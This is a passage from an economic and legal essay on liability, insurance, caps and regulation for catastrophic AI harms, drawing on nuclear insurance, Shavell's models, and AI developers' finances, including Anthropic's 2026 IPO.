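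The model for Trout's plan is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear plant operators and which, according to Allen, Congress most recently extended to 2065. Allen writes that private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay. The Act covers losses in three layers. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers provide the first, about $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively pays the second, about $13 billion. Allen explains that the industry raises its share through charges after an accident. The government covers the remaining losses.

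Trout and colleagues credit the Act with giving insurers the confidence to cover more of the risk. They also observe that it has brought the government modest net revenue, unlike the federal terrorism insurance programme, which they call a straight subsidy. But revenue collected before any major disaster does not show that the nuclear industry is unsubsidised. The subsidy is the premium that a private insurer would have charged to cover the top layer, and the industry benefits from it even in years without an accident.

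It is also hard to tell how much difference the Act's cap made, because insurers entered a market in which the industry shared large losses and the government provided a financial backstop for everyone. Either arrangement might have persuaded them to enter without a cap on liability.

Allen favours a similar structure for AI, with federal money available only after insurers and the industry have paid, but he doubts that lawmakers could copy the Act closely. The Act covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. Lawmakers would have to define in advance which failures count as catastrophes. Otherwise, Allen warns, there could be disputes like the one over roughly $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who disagreed about whether the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 was an act of war.

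*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) would make the government responsible for losses that no insurer could carry. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes nearly the opposite of a cap. It also calls for insurance requirements, but for catastrophes too large to insure it would expand punitive damages, which go beyond the harm done. A developer might then pay heavily for a near miss, while it still had the money.

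### Whether insurers would reward care

In the example, the social cost is 10.44 if insurers can observe care and 100 if they cannot, so the result depends heavily on whether insurers can tell a careful AI firm from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect that they will not, because of what happened with cyber insurance. In 2012 the American government hoped that insurers would work out which security measures were effective and offer discounts for adopting them. Instead, most insurers sent questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI will be even harder to assess and that competing insurers will not spend the money to do it properly. If premiums do not reflect care, compulsory cover could make AI firms less careful than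 they would be with no insurance.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful about what insurers can learn. Trout notes that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and that testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour is much cheaper than testing a nuclear plant. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers with very little data estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of reactor operation. This turned out to be the right order of magnitude, unlike the government's estimate at the time of once in 20,000 years.

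Nuclear insurers also had good ways to monitor plants. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. The utilities also own a mutual that insures them, and its members must join an industry body that conducts its own inspections. When one utility ignored warnings, that body took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

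Trout partly agrees with the sceptics. In the 2025 article, Trout expects that under a broad requirement with low limits, insurers would behave as Schwarcz and Wolff describe, competing for customers and waiting to learn the risks from claims. Trout would rather require a few large developers to carry catastrophe cover and have them form a mutual. The nuclear record makes it plausible that such an insurer could monitor its members' care well, but AI systems change much faster than reactors, so an inspection could soon be out of date.

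Trout also argues that crude premiums still do some good, because they rise with the amount of activity and discourage firms from doing too much. But they can also deter worthwhile activity. Trout reports that insurers facing a new catastrophic risk either refuse to cover it or ask for more than 10% of the policy limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber cover. In the example, a fair premium for cover of 500 is 0.4% of the limit if the firm is careful and 10% if it takes no care. An insurer that could not tell the difference might charge every firm the higher premium of 50. The operator in the earlier example would then never run its system, which is worth 15 to it, even though the system would produce a net gain of 5.18 with efficient care.

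### The cost of strict liability to victims

Trout's plan and the European Parliament's both combine a cap with strict liability. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026) argues that strict liability could leave victims worse off. Many injured people already have health insurance or other cover. If AI companies must insure against the same injuries, the public pays for the cover twice, the second time through higher prices. Strict liability may well make AI safer than negligence does, since it is hard to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. But if the gain in safety is worth less than the extra cost of insurance, the people the rule is meant to protect end up worse off. Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so the argument may reach American judges.

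The objection about double insurance is strongest for ordinary injuries to an AI company's own customers, who have health insurance and would also pay for the company's liability through its prices. It is weaker when a delivery robot hits a cyclist who may never have bought anything from the company. A cap does little to answer the objection, because most of the double insurance would be for injuries that cost far less than the ceiling.

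## Whether AI firms could pay, and remedies for those that could not

Whether an AI firm is judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim as well as the firm's wealth. The delivery-robot firm with €10 million in assets could not pay for a €50 million fire, but it could pay €1 million to an injured cyclist.

### From small operators to conglomerates

Small operators can run out of money even when each claim is modest, because copies of one program tend to fail in the same way. Suppose a start-up with assets of €10 million sells software that reads X-rays, and a bad update makes it miss tumours in 400 patients. If each patient has a claim for €250,000, the start-up owes €100 million. Insurance would help, but specialist AI insurers were offering at most $50 million of cover per customer in 2026. The patients might have a better chance of full payment if the law let them sue the hospital or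 the developer of the underlying model.

In 2025, Trout asked whether large AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one firm. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several. The $20 billion is therefore a limit on what insurance could contribute, not an estimate of the harm AI might do. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover for new AI risks, less than 2% of that limit.

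Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion, because in mid-2025 they had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions. The same bill would probably have bankrupted most AI start-ups, whose main assets were algorithms, brands and skilled staff. These are hard to turn into cash, and staff in California can leave for a competitor because the state does not enforce non-compete clauses. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which might have raised the money or might have lost its investors. Anthropic, then earning about $2 billion a year, was a possible exception among the start-ups.

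Anthropic's financial position has since changed greatly. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reads the company's October prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most of that probably went to the company, because it planned to sell 97% of the shares on offer itself, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier.

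A judgment of $20 billion would hurt Anthropic but should not bankrupt it. A judgment of $200 billion, the level at which Trout once suggested capping liability, might well do so. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note that relies on other outlets, puts the payments due in the year from 30 September at $69.8 billion. That is about as much as Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. According to the same note, about $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions or come with rights to terminate, so the company could escape some of them.

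The conglomerates' main advantage is now their large, profitable businesses outside frontier AI, rather than their cash. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta therefore had less. Their other businesses, however, could keep earning money after an AI disaster, and lenders would accept those businesses as security. But even a conglomerate is judgment-proof against a pandemic that costs $10 trillion.

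Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that one insurer, or the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also says its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how likely such an incident is. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one large bill, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

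### Why market value is not money for victims

On its first day of trading, Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. By the afternoon its shares had fallen from a peak of almost $115 to about $95, which cut its value by roughly $350 billion, though there had been no accident.

Market value is the price investors put on a company's future profits, and the company doesn't hold that money. To raise money for victims, it would have to borrow or sell new shares after the disaster, when customers may be leaving and governments may be restricting its models. Suppose the business is worth $400 billion after the disaster, before it pays any claims. Investors would provide at most $400 billion, whatever its market value had been before the disaster, so if the company owed victims $500 billion, it would go bankrupt.

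Victims would then have to share what was left. In an American bankruptcy, they usually rank behind lenders with collateral and alongside ordinary suppliers. If a company with $200 billion owed $300 billion to victims and $100 billion to cloud providers for broken contracts, each would get half of what it was owed, so the victims would receive $150 billion. Large computing commitments can therefore reduce what victims recover, even if the company has plenty of cash on the day of the accident. Victims may also receive shares in the reorganised company, though the business will have been damaged. A trust for asbestos victims received shares in the manufacturer Johns-Manville in this way.

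A company's market value affects how careful it is more than how much it can pay victims. Shareholders lose that value in a disaster whether or not victims receive any of it, so a company worth more than a trillion dollars can lose far more than its cash. This is a good reason to expect rich developers to be more careful than their cash alone would suggest. The incentive is weaker if a company believes it will fail anyway unless it moves fast. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own development.

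### Requiring assets or insurance in advance

In 2005, Shavell compared minimum asset requirements with compulsory insurance. He imagines a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but this person expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of insurance, the premium is $5,000, which brings the cost of the activity closer to the expected harm. Insurance also increases the reward for care if the insurer can observe it. Reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves the person $100 without insurance, but lowers the premium by $500 with it.

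A minimum-asset rule is cruder because it excludes firms with too little to lose but doesn't change how much care the others take. In the worked example, the system run by a start-up with assets of €100 million costs society €23.2 million. If the system is worth €15 million, excluding the start-up saves society €8.2 million, but if it is worth €30 million, excluding it loses society €6.8 million. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always below the full harm, because a firm that could pay for nearly all of the harm behaves almost as well as one that could pay for all of it.

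Compulsory insurance works better than a minimum-asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes. When they cannot, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, and a minimum-asset requirement may be better. Paying the premium weakens that incentive further, since someone who spends $10,000 of their $100,000 on it has at most $90,000 left to lose. It is doubtful whether insurers can tell careful AI firms from careless ones, so a minimum-asset requirement is a serious alternative to the compulsory insurance that most AI proposals favour.

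The main objection is that the rule shuts out small firms, including some that would benefit society. But companies can raise capital to meet it, and Shavell points to a model by Rohan Pitchford in which owners do so and then take more care. The money would also have to stay available. A company can show regulators billions in the bank while owing suppliers far more, so a locked deposit or a bond would work better than a test of net worth.

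Both requirements can work without a cap, or with one at least as high as the required amount. Requiring assets of 400 achieves little if liability is capped at 100, because the better-funded firm that replaces the start-up would still spend only 3.22 on care.

### Charging for danger before the catastrophe

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues for punitive damages after a near miss. American courts normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop.

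Suppose the start-up's system causes ten small accidents, each with harm of 5, for every catastrophe with harm of 1,000, and that the same precautions prevent both. The start-up can pay only 100 of the 1,000, which leaves 900 unpaid. Adding 90 to the damages for each small accident covers this shortfall, and the start-up can afford it. Its spending on care rises from 4.03 to 7.92, which is the efficient level for the two kinds of accident together.

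This remedy depends on smaller failures coming before a catastrophe. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, courts have no earlier case in which to award the damages. A developer could also prevent the small accidents with a patch that leaves the larger danger in place. Juries would have to guess how close a minor incident came to disaster. Constitutional law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful, and the award here is eighteen times the ordinary damages.

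A cap defeats Weil's plan if it covers punitive damages and is lower than the awards. A cap of 20 per accident would reduce the start-up's care to 4.80. Legislators who want both a cap and Weil's plan would have to exempt punitive damages from the cap.

Trout's 2024 plan for the government to cover uninsurable losses avoids the need for a warning. Developers would pay the government a fee based on the danger their systems pose. With a liability cap of 500, for example, the fee would be the probability of an accident multiplied by the 500 of harm above the cap. A careful operator would pay a fee of 1 and a careless one 50, and an operator able to pay the first 500 of harm would spend the efficient 7.82 on care. For a disaster that leaves nobody to compensate, Trout treats the fee as a tax on risk, and the revenue could fund safety work.

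Government cover is the remedy that fits best with a cap, because its fee charges developers for the losses that the cap removes from their liability. It doesn't strictly need a cap, because the government only has to decide where its own responsibility begins. Its weakness is that officials setting the fee would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, under pressure from companies that want a low estimate. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's, and they earn more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. This rewards honesty under certain assumptions, but it can't provide knowledge that none of the experts has.

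Shavell has also proposed that injurers pay the state, though for a much more ordinary risk. Under the rule in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), owners of self-driving cars would be strictly liable for accidents and would pay damages to the state instead of to the victims. When two cars collide, both owners have affected the risk by deciding which car to buy and how much to use it. An owner who receives full compensation has less reason to avoid being hit. If each owner bears their own losses and pays the state for the other's, each faces the whole cost of the collision.

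Injured people would then depend on their own insurance, which is harsh for a pedestrian who has none. Victims who receive nothing from a claim also have less reason to report the accident. The scheme does not help with owners who cannot pay, either. It could still work under a cap as high as the €10 million that Germany sets for automated driving, because few collisions between two cars cause that much harm, but a low cap would stop it from working.

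### Making other companies and investors pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of the harm, it should pay what it can and the other frontier developers should owe the rest. This would give developers a reason to monitor one another, and they understand the technology better than insurers or regulators do.

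Suppose five rivals share the 900 that the start-up cannot pay. The start-up's own exposure is still 100, so it still spends 3.22 on care. If the rivals could make it spend the efficient 7.82, their expected payments would fall by 16.2 in total, while the start-up would spend an extra 4.6. The rivals could cover that 4.6 themselves and still be 11.6 better off. But each rival would save only 3.24, which is less than the extra care costs, so none would pay for it alone. They would need an organisation that could inspect and punish its members, like the one the American nuclear industry created.

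Such an organisation might use safety as an excuse to exclude new competitors, and careful firms would resent paying for careless ones. It would also help less if all the developers made the same mistake. A cap on the start-up's own liability defeats the plan, because a firm that owes only 100 leaves no unpaid debt for the others to share. A cap on each rival's contribution is less damaging, as long as enough money is still at stake to make monitoring worthwhile.

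Making parent companies liable is a more obvious remedy. If a rich parent had to pay the debts of an AI subsidiary with assets of 20, the subsidiary's care in the example would rise from zero to 7.82. The parent could respond by selling the business, as large oil companies have done with ageing wells, so the rule would have to keep applying after the sale. Extending liability to lenders is less promising. A lender that might have to pay for an accident charges more for its loans, and the borrower pays the extra amount even if no accident happens. Shavell notes, again citing Pitchford, that the borrower then has less to lose and so less reason to take care.

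Liability could also reach shareholders. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should owe the company's unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall. Managers would then see the share price fall as soon as investors thought the company was becoming dangerous.

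But shareholders may have little say over safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust can appoint a majority of the board. Neither that share nor the trust's has any economic rights. If liability followed economic ownership, neither share would carry any liability, and ordinary investors would pay for decisions they could not control. Shares might also move to investors abroad whom American courts could not reach. A cap on the company's liability defeats both shareholder and parent liability, since neither can owe more on the company's behalf than the company does.

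### Safety rules alongside liability

Direct regulation does not depend on whether a firm can pay. A regulator can require testing before release and stop a firm that refuses, even if the firm has no assets.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two systems by who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability does better on knowledge, because companies usually understand their own products best, and on cost, because courts act only after an accident. Regulation does better when injurers cannot pay for the harm or when victims cannot trace it to them. Frontier AI developers know more about the risks than officials do but could not pay for the worst accidents, so it makes sense to use both liability and regulation.

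A second article of the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows how to combine liability with regulation. A regulator that cannot tell how dangerous each firm is sets one standard for all. If firms also face liability, the standard can be lower than it would be alone, because firms that could do more harm have a reason to exceed it. Suppose the regulator requires every firm in the worked example to spend at least 5 on care. The start-up with assets of 100 raises its spending from 3.22 to 5, and the social cost falls from 23.2 to 13.2. A company able to pay for all the harm still spends 7.82.

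Regulation also makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic tells investors that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could weaken its position against competitors. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, at least within one country.

To regulate safety directly, the regulator has to know which precautions work. Shavell's 2005 article leaves direct regulation out of its model by assuming that the state cannot observe how much care a firm takes, which may be close to the truth for AI. If a firm spent 5 on paperwork, the probability of an accident would not fall. Rules may also become outdated within months, so complying with them should not protect a firm from liability if it knew of a danger they did not cover.

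Regulation can work alongside a liability cap, but the requirement then has to be set much more accurately. With a cap of 100, the rich company in the example also spends only the required 5, and the social cost of its system rises from 9.82 to 13.2. The regulator could prevent this by requiring 7.82, but only if it knew that this was the right figure.
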